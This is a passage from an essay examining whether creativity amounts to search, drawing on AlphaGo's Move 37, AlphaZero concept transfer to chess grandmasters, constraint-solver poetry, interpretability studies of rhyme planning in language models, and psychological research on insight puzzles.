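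The second part of the objection concerns the sixty-move limit. An earlier paper by members of the same group found improvement only up to about move 60, but a full game lasts around 240 moves and its most important decisions usually come later. tuesdaybornwhale concludes from this that professionals have copied the programs' openings without getting better at the later, more important decisions.

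The criticism of the novelty measure is sound. To separate memory from understanding, a study would have to count new local patterns rather than new whole-board sequences. The conclusion that players haven't really improved is less well supported, because it rests partly on one player's experience of how much of the opening is automatic. We would also expect better openings if AlphaGo had changed opening theory, and Move 37 was an opening move. But adopting new patterns is a smaller achievement than learning to think differently about the whole game.

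Move 37 by itself probably taught players little. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that human play shifted about 18 months after AlphaGo's match, when Leela Zero, a free, open-source program, became available. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports this. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Players seem to have needed a program they could consult at home before they could use what Move 37 had shown was possible.

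Other records suggest a more limited change. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves. The study looked at the first two moves, so it would not detect a change in how people play shoulder hits. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, professionals' choices have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, so players can depart from their predecessors while becoming more alike.

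Lee thinks the best players have moved past copying. At a public event in September 2026, he said that a professional who understands just three out of ten AI moves can be a top player (Jang, 2026). He also said that after years of study, professionals have started to play a human kind of Go again. That same year Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a handicap of roughly one extra move at the start (Lantz, *go lives*). The result is impressive, but there is no earlier match of the same kind to compare it with.

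Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn ideas from a program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) cite Move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. To find more such knowledge in AlphaZero, they took lines of play that the program preferred to the alternatives it had examined, and searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the preferred lines. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to solve new positions of the same kind, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

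They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had wanted for it. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because that pawn has moved. A grandmaster called another idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

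The experiment had only four players, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All the players went through the same stages, so the results can't show how much they would have gained from studying an arbitrary set of strange AlphaZero moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may partly have primed the players to look for counterintuitive ideas. Even so, the puzzles after training were new, so the players could not have solved them from memory. The experiment is better evidence than the Go records that people can take an idea from a program and apply it themselves.

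### Could AlphaGo use what it knew anywhere else?

Besides AlphaGo's influence, Halina considers whether the program solves problems as creative animals do. She makes this comparison because animal psychologists have had to devise tests for subjects that can't explain themselves. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a long string. To get it, a bird has to repeatedly pull up a length of string and hold it down with a foot. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then completed the sequence of about thirty steps without an error on its first trial. Some researchers infer that such birds have tried out the actions in their minds.

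Inferences like this can go wrong. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. Researchers suggested that she understood what hooks do, but later work found that making hooked tools is normal behaviour for wild crows of her species. Experimenters therefore try to rule out practice and instinct before crediting an animal with insight.

One of the two abilities that matter most to Halina is trying out actions in the mind, and she thinks tree search is a reasonable counterpart to it. AlphaGo can simulate a move without having to play it. The comparison with the raven is loose, however, because AlphaGo already knew the task, even though the position before Move 37 was new to it. The program had played an enormous number of Go games, so in that respect it was more like a human expert than a raven facing a string for the first time.

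AlphaGo lacked the other ability, which is using general knowledge of how things work to solve a different kind of problem. Its networks took in a 19-by-19 board, and its training assumed Chinese rules with 7.5 points added to White's score to make up for moving second. Halina mentions two slightly different variants. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points. In the Korean game *bangneki*, the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the losing margin. People who know Go can usually adapt to such changes, but AlphaGo could not play either variant successfully. It would have been especially unsuited to *bangneki* because it was trained only to win, regardless of the margin.

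Tree search could have helped with part of this problem. If programmers had added the corner bonus to AlphaGo's scoring rules, its fast simulated games would have counted the bonus correctly, but its value network would have kept evaluating positions by the old rules until someone retrained it. Silver conceded the general point to MIT Technology Review, saying that people can cope with changed rules without needing "another 2,000 years". Some newer programs are less rigid. The one on tuesdaybornwhale's home computer gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board with 7.5 extra points, and 44% with 6.5. But the program's makers expected that number to vary, and adjusting to a rule they never thought of is much harder.

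It would be unfair to deny that AlphaGo was creative just because it could do only one thing, since nobody expects a composer to be good at chemistry. Halina therefore concludes that AlphaGo was creative, though its process was unlike an animal's. But a small change to the scoring tests understanding as well as breadth, because a player who understands why a move works can usually tell whether it will still work when the corners are worth more.

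Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that understanding is central to creativity. They say a creator has to understand the history of the ideas being used well enough to extend it, while a derivative system rearranges finished results. Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. One series of choices led to a skull, and the small network that drew it was neatly organised, so that changing one number opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. Researchers then trained a similar network to copy the finished picture directly, and it drew almost the same skull but had a tangled internal organisation.

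Budd and Scarfe place AlphaGo and AlphaZero on the creative side of this line. AlphaZero had no human games to rearrange, and every move it favoured had a history in earlier games of self-play. They therefore call Move 37 "an authentic creative discovery". The argument fits AlphaZero better than AlphaGo, which did learn from human games, but AlphaGo can't simply have copied a move to which its imitation network gave such a low probability. Budd and Scarfe also require a creator's way of working to produce such things systematically, since a monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance would never do it again. KataGo provides some support here, since Move 37 is a natural candidate for its network too.

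They nonetheless classify the creativity of both programs as exploratory, and argue that the understanding behind it is shallow. As evidence, they cite a study in which researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program played Go badly but won 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. After KataGo's developers trained it against such tricks, these attacks still worked 17.5% of the time. Human experts can learn to use these tricks too. Budd and Scarfe observe that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would be very hard to beat by playing badly.

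These defeats show that a program can find excellent moves without a reliable grasp of the game. Whether they make Move 37 less creative depends on how creativity is defined. If only the product matters, a blunder in another game is irrelevant. Budd and Scarfe think the process matters too, and on their view AlphaGo was creative to the limited extent that it understood what it was doing. Some philosophers go further and hold that only an agent with aims or intentions can be creative.

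### From one move to three claims

Move 37 supports the sufficiency claim, that search can produce new, surprising and valuable results. The idea behind the move was new to experts, AlphaGo's designers did not build it in, and the program found it by heuristic search. The evidence is weakest on value, because KataGo rates other moves about as highly, so playing an ordinary move would have made little difference to AlphaGo's position. Much of the move's worth lay in showing players that a kind of move they had dismissed was playable. If that seems insufficient, AlphaGo's other innovations and the chess ideas that were new to grandmasters also support the claim.

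Move 37 is good evidence about problems that resemble Go, but much weaker evidence about the ill-defined problems that Newell, Shaw and Simon also hoped to explain. Go has a short list of exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. A novelist has no such test of success and can't write a million endings to find the best one.

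Move 37 gives very little support to the process claim, that people create by searching. Budd and Scarfe note that AlphaZero examines thousands of times more positions than a human grandmaster does. A person who found the same move would have to rely much more on judgement, and judgement could be enough, since KataGo's network proposes the move without looking ahead. If long search and trained judgement can both produce the same move, we can't infer from the move which of them people use.

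Move 37 is also an odd example to use in explaining human creativity, because the striking fact about it is that people hadn't found it. A defender of the process claim can argue that they missed it because human players search with heuristics, which led them to ignore the fifth line. Halina gives a similar explanation when she compares Go proverbs to functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual use. This plausibly explains why people missed the move, but not how they come up with the ideas they do have.

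The reduction claim, that creativity is nothing more than search, would gain support only if AlphaGo's search had done all the creative work. But people also contributed a good deal. They invented Go, a game that still held surprises after thousands of years, set the goal of winning, and supplied some 160,000 games for the imitation network to learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games, but people had still invented Go and set the goal. After the match, people worked out what Move 37 implied for other positions and turned it into a lesson.

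AlphaGo was given both the game and the goal, but that doesn't make Move 37 any less creative. Lee Sedol didn't invent Go either, and nobody thinks he is less creative for that. However, Move 37 is limited in what it can prove about creativity in general, because inventing a game and deciding what is worth pursuing can also be creative, and AlphaGo did neither.

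## Is writing under constraints a search?

Verse is the other favourite illustration of the problem-solving account because a poet has to meet several requirements at once. A line in a rhymed poem must fit the metre, end on the right sound, obey grammar, make sense after the line before it and keep the poem's tone. Changing a word to fix the metre may spoil the sense, so the poet can't settle the requirements one at a time. This is constraint satisfaction, and it resembles the puzzle where every row, column and diagonal must add up to 15.

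Writing under constraints resembles a search more closely when the requirements are easy to check. Anyone can count syllables, and a pronouncing dictionary settles most questions of rhyme, but there is no such test for sense or tone.

### Working backwards from a rhyme

Suppose a poem begins "The station lamps were dim with rain", and the poet wants a second line of eight words that rhymes with it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000⁸, or 10³², strings of eight words. A computer checking a billion strings a second would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe to finish. The strings include every good eight-word line the vocabulary allows, as Borges's imaginary Library of Babel includes every good book, but generating and testing them all is hopeless.

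Rhyme alone doesn't narrow the search much. If 40 of the 10,000 words rhyme with "rain", requiring one of them at the end only reduces the number of strings to 4 × 10²⁹. Grammar, sense and metre rule out far more, provided the poet applies them while building the line instead of testing finished strings.

The order of the choices matters too. A poet working from left to right might get as far as "And no one saw her leave the" and find that 50 words would make sense next. If one word in 250 rhymes with "rain", there is about an 82% chance that none of the 50 does and the line fails at its last word.

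Starting with the rhyme avoids these dead ends. Perhaps five of the 40 rhymes suit a wet station at night, including "train" and "pane". If the poet can think of ten ways to lead up to each rhyme, such as "leave the train" or "miss the train", and twenty openings for each of those, there are 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 lines to consider. One is "And no one saw her leave the train."

These figures are invented, and they leave out the hardest part, which is how the ten phrases and twenty openings come to mind. They come from years of reading and talking, which have already ruled out almost everything else, so the poet doesn't go through the whole vocabulary to find them. A good heuristic keeps the search small, as it does in AlphaGo.

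### Giving a poem to a constraint solver

In *Harnessing Constraint Programming for Poetry Composition*, Toivanen, Järvisalo and Toivonen treated writing verse as a constraint satisfaction problem. They used a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that takes a list of choices and a list of rules and looks for a combination of choices that follows every rule.

Their system first picks a four-line stanza at random from a collection of human poems and records each word's part of speech as a template for a new poem. It then lists candidate words for each position, using words related to the user's topic where it can. The solver must fill every position with exactly one of its candidates. Other rules exclude a poem if two words that should rhyme don't, or if a line has the wrong number of syllables. When no poem can satisfy every rule, the solver can treat the rules as preferences. It might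 first minimize the number of failed rhymes, and then the number of lines with the wrong syllable count.

For the topic "music", the solver produced a stanza beginning "Music swells, accent practises, traditionalism marches!" Toivanen and colleagues then required alternate lines to rhyme, and "marches" became "hears" to rhyme with "disappears" two lines later. When they also banned the letter o, "traditionalism" became "theatre" and the third line became "And then, singing directly a universe she disappears!" The stanza obeys all the rules, but its meaning is unclear.

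| Requirement | How Toivanen and colleagues encode it |
|---|---|
| Rhyme | A list of rhyming words, and the positions that must rhyme |
| Metre | A syllable count for each line, with similar rules possible for stress |
| Grammar | Parts of speech taken from a human poem, and rules such as agreement between a pronoun and the next verb |
| Sense | Candidate words related to the topic |
| Tone | A suggestion that the solver could favour soft or harsh sounds |

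The rules for rhyme and metre state what a poet would want, but the entries for sense and tone are substitutes, because a poem can contain words about music without saying anything about it. Much of whatever sense the poems have comes from the human poet who supplied the skeleton. Toivanen and colleagues thought extra rules improved the poems but left a proper evaluation for later work.

They describe their rules as specifying a conceptual space, in Boden's sense, which their solver then searches. They suggest that a system that could also revise its own rules might eventually reach transformational creativity.

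### Do constraints make people more creative?

If writing is a search, a constraint might help a writer by leaving less to search. *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) tested whether constraints help writers. The title refers to the children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only 50 different words after his publisher challenged him to.

In the first experiment, 64 American undergraduates wrote two-line rhymes for greetings such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one block they had to include a given noun, such as "frog", "vest" or "harp", and in the other no noun was required. Half the students did the constrained block first. Three student judges, who didn't know the hypothesis or which rhymes came from which block, rated each rhyme's creativity from 1 to 10. The second experiment used the same design with 48 new participants, except that they first wrote down the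 nouns that came to mind and then had to use those. Haught-Tromp left out seven participants in all, mostly for incomplete answers or not following the instructions.

| Average creativity rating | Given nouns | Own nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with a required noun | 5.18 | 5.13 |
| Rhymes without one | 4.29 | 4.36 |
| Without one, written first | 3.83 | 4.14 |
| Without one, written second | 4.80 | 4.60 |

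Rhymes with a required noun scored almost a point higher than rhymes without one. People also wrote better unconstrained rhymes after practising with the constraint. For "Feel better", someone who began without a constraint wrote "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better." Someone who had just written constrained rhymes hoped the reader would soon feel better "Than a mouse with 1,000 lbs. of cheddar."

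Haught-Tromp explains the effect in terms of search. People search their strongest associations first because those are the easiest to reach, so someone writing a birthday rhyme thinks of cake and candles and produces a cliché. If the rhyme must include a frog, those associations aren't enough, and the writer has to look further.

The constrained rhymes may have seemed more creative simply because of their required nouns. The judges didn't know the conditions, but they could see the frog, and a birthday rhyme with a frog in it is unusual however the writer came up with it. This can't explain why the unconstrained rhymes improved, because they had no required noun. Practice probably can't explain it either, since in the first experiment the constrained rhymes were no better when people wrote them second. Still, Haught-Tromp collected finished rhymes and ratings, with no record of what people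 considered and rejected, so the results fit the process claim, that people create by searching, but don't test it directly.

Constraints don't always help. In a survey of earlier research, Haught-Tromp separates limits on the task from social pressure, and reports that people become less creative when someone watches them, when they expect to be judged or when they work for an agreed reward. One study in the survey found that limits on the task helped only motivated participants. Too many rules can also leave a writer with nothing creative to do, if they allow only one continuation at each step. Haught-Tromp's experiments compared one constraint with none, so they can't show how many would be best.

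### A novel without the letter e

In 1969 the French writer Georges Perec published *La Disparition*, a 300-page novel that never uses the letter e. Perec belonged to Oulipo, a group of writers who experiment with formal rules. E is the most common letter in French, and a writer who avoids it cannot use the usual words for "I", "she" and "and".

Perec's rule against using the letter e removed some of the books he could have written and added none, since every sentence in the novel was available to him before he adopted the rule. But most French sentences that come readily to mind contain an e, so the rule also made him look for sentences he would otherwise have had no reason to form. A defender of the search account can accept both effects, because a constraint can change a writer's heuristics as well as the test that a finished sentence has to pass.

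The plot is harder to account for. Perec turned his rule into his subject: the title means "The Disappearance", and the characters look for a missing man and for something else missing that they can't name. Toivanen and colleagues' solver also had a banned letter, but it could only replace words that contained that letter. Anyone who says Perec found the idea for the plot by searching has to specify the space he searched and the test the idea passed.

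The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak gives a smaller example in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025). While writing "The Sifter", a poem about memory in old age, he needed a rhyme for "rake" and found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary. It led him to "last year's first snowflake", an image of something beautiful that can't have survived. It never snows where he lives, and he says the image didn't come from his own experience.

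Looking through a rhyming dictionary is plainly a search, because the writer has a list of candidates and tests each one. But after Holyoak found a word in the dictionary, he still had to see what to do with it. His hardest problem had come earlier, when for about two months he couldn't reconcile rhymed stanzas with the scattered memories he wanted to include. Then sea grass swaying off a Swedish island reminded him of the classical Chinese poems he had once translated. He decided to alternate formal stanzas with short, bare fragments, which meant choosing his own constraints rather than receiving them ready-made as a solver does. He finished the poem within weeks.

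Holyoak's account is introspective, like Simon's story of the cascade of pools, but it is more reliable in one respect, because Holyoak wrote notes as soon as he finished the poem.

### How a language model plans a rhyme

Researchers can examine the inside of a language model to study when it chooses a rhyme word, which they can't do with a poet. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training is to predict the next token. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could write a rhyming line. It could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme at the end, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and then the words that lead up to it.

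Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, writes rhyming verse (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to show that it didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

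A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, so researchers trained a second system to break this activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether this activity influenced the line, Lindsey and colleagues changed it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme. They also tried adding features at other words in the prompt, but this worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

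The rest of the line also changed. Adding "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. The model was working backwards from the rhyme, much like the poet who begins with "train".

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they present the carrot couplet as a success chosen from a larger number of attempts. The experiment also shows only limited search. The model had at least two candidate rhymes and wrote towards one of them, but nothing indicates that it composed several lines, compared them and discarded the worse ones.

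Other models seem to plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on rhyming couplets. By altering features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, they could often make the larger models end the second line on a different sound. But the words before the new rhyme set it up no better than the original words did. These models mostly carry the sound forward and look for a matching word near the end, like the poet writing from left to right. Even the largest produced a full rhyme only about 60% of the time.

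The evidence on other open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 of them, some quite small. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, but found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on that activity. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried something like the Anthropic experiment on four small models. When Jacopin added a word at the line break, the models usually began the next line with that word and kept the same rhyme. Even replacing all of the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

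These experiments use different methods, each of which can fail to detect a plan. They suggest that many models have information about a rhyme early on, but fewer use it to shape the rest of the line. Two programs can therefore produce equally good couplets in different ways, so a couplet is poor evidence of how it was written. For the same reason, a human poet's couplet is poor evidence for or against the process claim.

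### The haircut poem

An episode from 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell search from memory. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models to write out long hidden reasoning before answering, where it could try out and correct ideas. A user gave it a task from *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's comic stories about two robot inventors, one of whom builds a machine that writes poetry. The model had to write a noble and tragic poem about a haircut, with love, treachery and retribution, in six rhymed lines in which every word begins with s.

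Earlier models had done badly at this. After some revision, o1-preview produced a version that met the requirements fairly well except for one stray "the". The user asked it to fix the errors, expecting it to change a word or two. After 14 seconds it returned the poem from the published English translation of Lem's book.

The user thought the search had gone deep enough to reach an answer that the model's training normally discouraged, since developers train models not to recite copyrighted text. Another user pointed out that the model discarded its hidden reasoning after each reply, so it had not carried out one long search. This second user thought the failed drafts in the conversation had made the constraints clearer. The first user replied that each draft still gave the next attempt a better starting point.

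The poem passes the test whether the model constructed it or reproduced it from its training data, so the poem alone can't show which happened. Someone else got GPT-4o, an older model, to write a poem that met the s rule, and it was about Samson, like the poem in the book. Any good search might arrive at Samson given a haircut, treachery, certain doom and the letter s, or GPT-4o may have partly reproduced the book's poem from its training data.

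Human writers also mix recall with search, as Simon did when a half-remembered table led him to the function he needed. But a recalled poem is not new, so this episode gives little support to the sufficiency claim, that search can produce results that are both new and valuable.

### What newer models can do

Later models follow writing rules much better, but they still struggle to follow many at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models tasks with between one and twelve rules and used a program to check each rule. One task was to write a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter e or any word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

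With eight rules, the models followed any given rule about 41% of the time, but followed all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. The best of them, GPT-5.5, fell below half once there were seven rules, though stronger models have appeared since. Vasileva found that the rules rarely interfered with one another and that the failures accumulated. A writer who follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all eight only 43% of the time.

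Avoiding a letter, as Perec did, was one of the rules that models followed almost as well when other rules were added. Their ability to follow rules about the structure of the whole text declined more. There is a similar difference in classical Chinese verse. In *Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026), a system for writing and refining such poems always rhymed correctly in four-line poems with five characters to a line, and got the pattern of tones right in 96% of the lines. Only 65% of these poems had the right pattern of tones throughout, and only 15% to 25% of eight-line poems did.

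Vasileva also tried two remedies that resemble planning and search. Making a model plan before it wrote didn't help. Giving it five attempts, a small generate-and-test search, let it cope with only one or two more rules. A longer search might do better, but this result is consistent with the worked example, in which most of the saving came from knowing what to try.

Models can also follow the rules and still sound alike. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models in 15 forms. Even the model with the smallest range used nearly 10,000 different pairs of rhyming words. But the most common 1% of each model's pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

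Haught-Tromp's explanation of clichés fits these results well, because the models can produce plenty of rhymes but keep using the most obvious ones. A strict form doesn't necessarily prevent this. Haiku, which have a fixed number of syllables in each line, shared more of their vocabulary with one another than poems in any other form did. Two models from different families began a haiku about prison with almost the same line, "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". A fixed syllable count may leave the obvious answer as easy to reach as before, whereas a requirement to include a frog rules it out.

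### Judging the result

A poem can satisfy every formal rule and still be dull. The day after Holyoak finished his poem "The Sifter", he gave GPT-5 the line from a television drama that had inspired it and asked for a poem of the same length, 18 lines. In under half a minute, the model produced regular, competently rhymed verse, including the lines "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay."

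Holyoak showed the two poems to a senior poet and editor and to an award-winning young poet, without saying who wrote which. Both poets correctly identified the model's poem. One found it "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the other called it a closed system of platitudes.

This study is very small, with one poem on each side and two readers. Holyoak wrote the human poem himself, and his readers knew that one of the two came from a machine. He spent three and a half months on his poem, while the model had one attempt and no criticism. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a fuller trial, in which people coached a model as they would a student in a poetry workshop. It reports that the model learned to write coherent free verse but couldn't reliably keep up strict metre and rhyme.

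A larger experiment, with prose, suggests that models can learn some of what expert readers value. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with three models at imitating 50 admired authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were trained further on those authors' complete works, the judges preferred the models' writing in 62%. Nobody had to write down what makes a sentence good, so the lack of a stated rule doesn't prove that a program can't learn to judge writing.

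Writing is hard to test exactly because its judges disagree. Non-expert judges in that experiment preferred the models' writing throughout. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured readers' agreement about writing quality on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained readers scored 0.41 and general readers 0.08. Programs aren't yet more reliable. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found that automatic measures of creativity often contradict one another, and that a language model judging the same text three times was consistent in only 40% of cases.

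AlphaGo could learn to evaluate positions because every game had a winner. A program searching for good lines of writing would have to learn from readers, and the results would depend heavily on which readers. For now, people often do the evaluating themselves. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for works made with AI, mentions En Shijima, who won a Japanese short-story award in 2026 and said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". When a program generates text and a person tests it, the process is a kind of search, but how the person judges the text is still unexplained.

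Holyoak's own judgment also shifted as he wrote. He had meant "The Sifter" to express resignation at losing the power to create. After finishing it, he noticed that it ended on a newborn's gaze and a hint of hope, and he kept the ending. If he had judged the poem by a test fixed at the start, that ending would have counted against it.

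## Do people search when they have a creative idea?

A finished poem shows little about how the poet found the words. To test the process claim, that people in fact create by searching, psychologists need records of people at work. Newell and Simon got theirs by asking people to say whatever came to mind while solving a problem.

### Thinking aloud

In one of their puzzles, people had to replace each letter with a digit in the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. Two 5s make 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. In the leftmost column, 5 plus G makes R, perhaps with another carried 1, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9. If someone says "R is odd", tries 9, gets stuck and goes back to try 7, they have described part of a path through a problem space.

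*The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) explains how Newell and Simon turned such a record into a theory of one person's thinking. They worked out the problem space from the concepts and moves the person mentioned, and translated each remark into a step through that space. Then, for each kind of move, they looked for what the situations where the person made it had in common, and wrote a rule that would produce it. Finally, they ran the rules as a program and compared its steps with the person's. This set a high standard, because the program had to be able to solve the puzzle to explain how a person did.

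The records are the most direct evidence for the process claim, since people describe trying a possibility, rejecting it and backing up. But the remarks have gaps that the researcher must fill by guessing, and more than one rule may explain the same move. Ohlsson, who trained in the method, adds that it had no systematic way to combine records from different people, and that Newell and Simon failed to find the general strategies they were looking for. Psychologists have since abandoned the method. Ohlsson still considers heuristic search the core of what we know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but he calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it doesn't explain where problem spaces and strategies come from.

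Creative ideas are also hard to study with think-aloud records, because people can only report thoughts they notice and can put into words. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein, who said that he rarely thought in words and sometimes tried to put a thought into words afterwards. They also cite experiments suggesting that people can't report some of the processes behind insight, in which a solution seems to arrive suddenly. If so, the record may be blank at the moment the idea forms.

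### Getting warmer

Psychologists study insight with puzzles that are easy to state but tend to leave people stuck until the answer occurs to them. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and take 60 days to cover a lake. On which day do they cover half of it? People may start calculating before they see that the answer is day 59.

*Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) used such puzzles to test a prediction of Newell and Simon's theory. If solvers choose moves by comparing their current position with the goal, they should have some sense of how far they have to go. Every 15 seconds, participants marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from cold to hot.

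The first experiment compared insight puzzles with multi-step problems, including some that search programs had already solved. The second compared insight puzzles with school algebra and gave people four minutes for each problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe left out participants who had solved too few problems for a comparison, leaving ratings from 19 people in the first experiment and 39 in the second. In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but hardly changed on insight puzzles.

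They measured this difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means warmth rose equally on both kinds of problem and positive numbers mean it rose more on the routine ones. The average was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A value of 0.35 means that if we picked an algebra problem and an insight puzzle that the same person had solved, leaving ties aside, warmth would have risen more on the algebra problem about two-thirds of the time and more on the insight puzzle about a third of the time.

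People were also poor judges of which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. On a similar scale, the match between these rankings and their results was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight puzzles, the latter indistinguishable from chance. The whole group's success rate predicted an individual's results on the insight puzzles much better, with a score of 0.77, so some of these puzzles were reliably harder than others even though people couldn't tell which. People also expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

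These results suggest that people solving insight puzzles don't accurately sense how close they are to the answer. They don't rule out search, because someone trying the numbers on a combination lock is searching but has no reason to feel warmer until the lock opens. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, feelings of warmth rose more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones, so people can also feel they are getting closer when they are heading for a wrong answer.

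Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that they had no clear definition of an insight problem and chose theirs largely because other researchers had called them that. They propose defining insight by a sudden jump in warmth. But then insight would be sudden by definition rather than as a discovery.

### The nine-dot problem

The best-studied insight puzzle shows how a search can go wrong when people follow a sense of progress. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the task is to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Fewer than 5% of people typically manage it in ten minutes, according to *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022).

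In one solution, the first line goes up the left column and continues one space past the top. The second runs diagonally down to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. The third goes back along the bottom row to the corner, and the last runs diagonally up through the centre.

Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive patterns as wholes, thought the puzzle was hard because people see a square and hesitate to draw outside it. If so, telling people they may leave the square should make the puzzle much easier. Kershaw and Ohlsson, in *Training for Insight*, cite two studies in which this hint worked only alongside other hints that gave away part of the solution, such as its first line. In one, by Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba, people drew outside the square after the hint but often still failed.

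In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle explained the difficulty of the nine-dot problem as a failure of heuristic search. In their model, people choose lines that cross out as many dots as possible. They accept a line if it crosses out at least the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. They look ahead one to four lines, and consider leaving the square only when they can't find an acceptable line inside it.

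The table applies this test to the solution above and to a natural failed attempt, which goes along the top, down the right side, back along the bottom and up the left side.

| Line | Dots it must cross out | Failed attempt | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both attempts score the same until the last line. Someone who looks only one or two lines ahead therefore has no reason to leave the square at the start, and has many promising attempts to try inside it first.

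The model also predicts, surprisingly, that the puzzle should be easier when only three lines are allowed. (Three lines can work because the dots have some width, so slightly tilted lines can cross a whole row and meet far outside the square.) Each line must then cross out three dots. The first can do so easily, but a second line that continues from it and stays inside the square can cross out at most two new ones. People should therefore notice sooner that their approach is failing. Ormerod and colleagues gave 136 adults one version or the other for ten minutes. In that time, 24 of 69 people solved the three-line version and 9 of 67 solved the four-line version.

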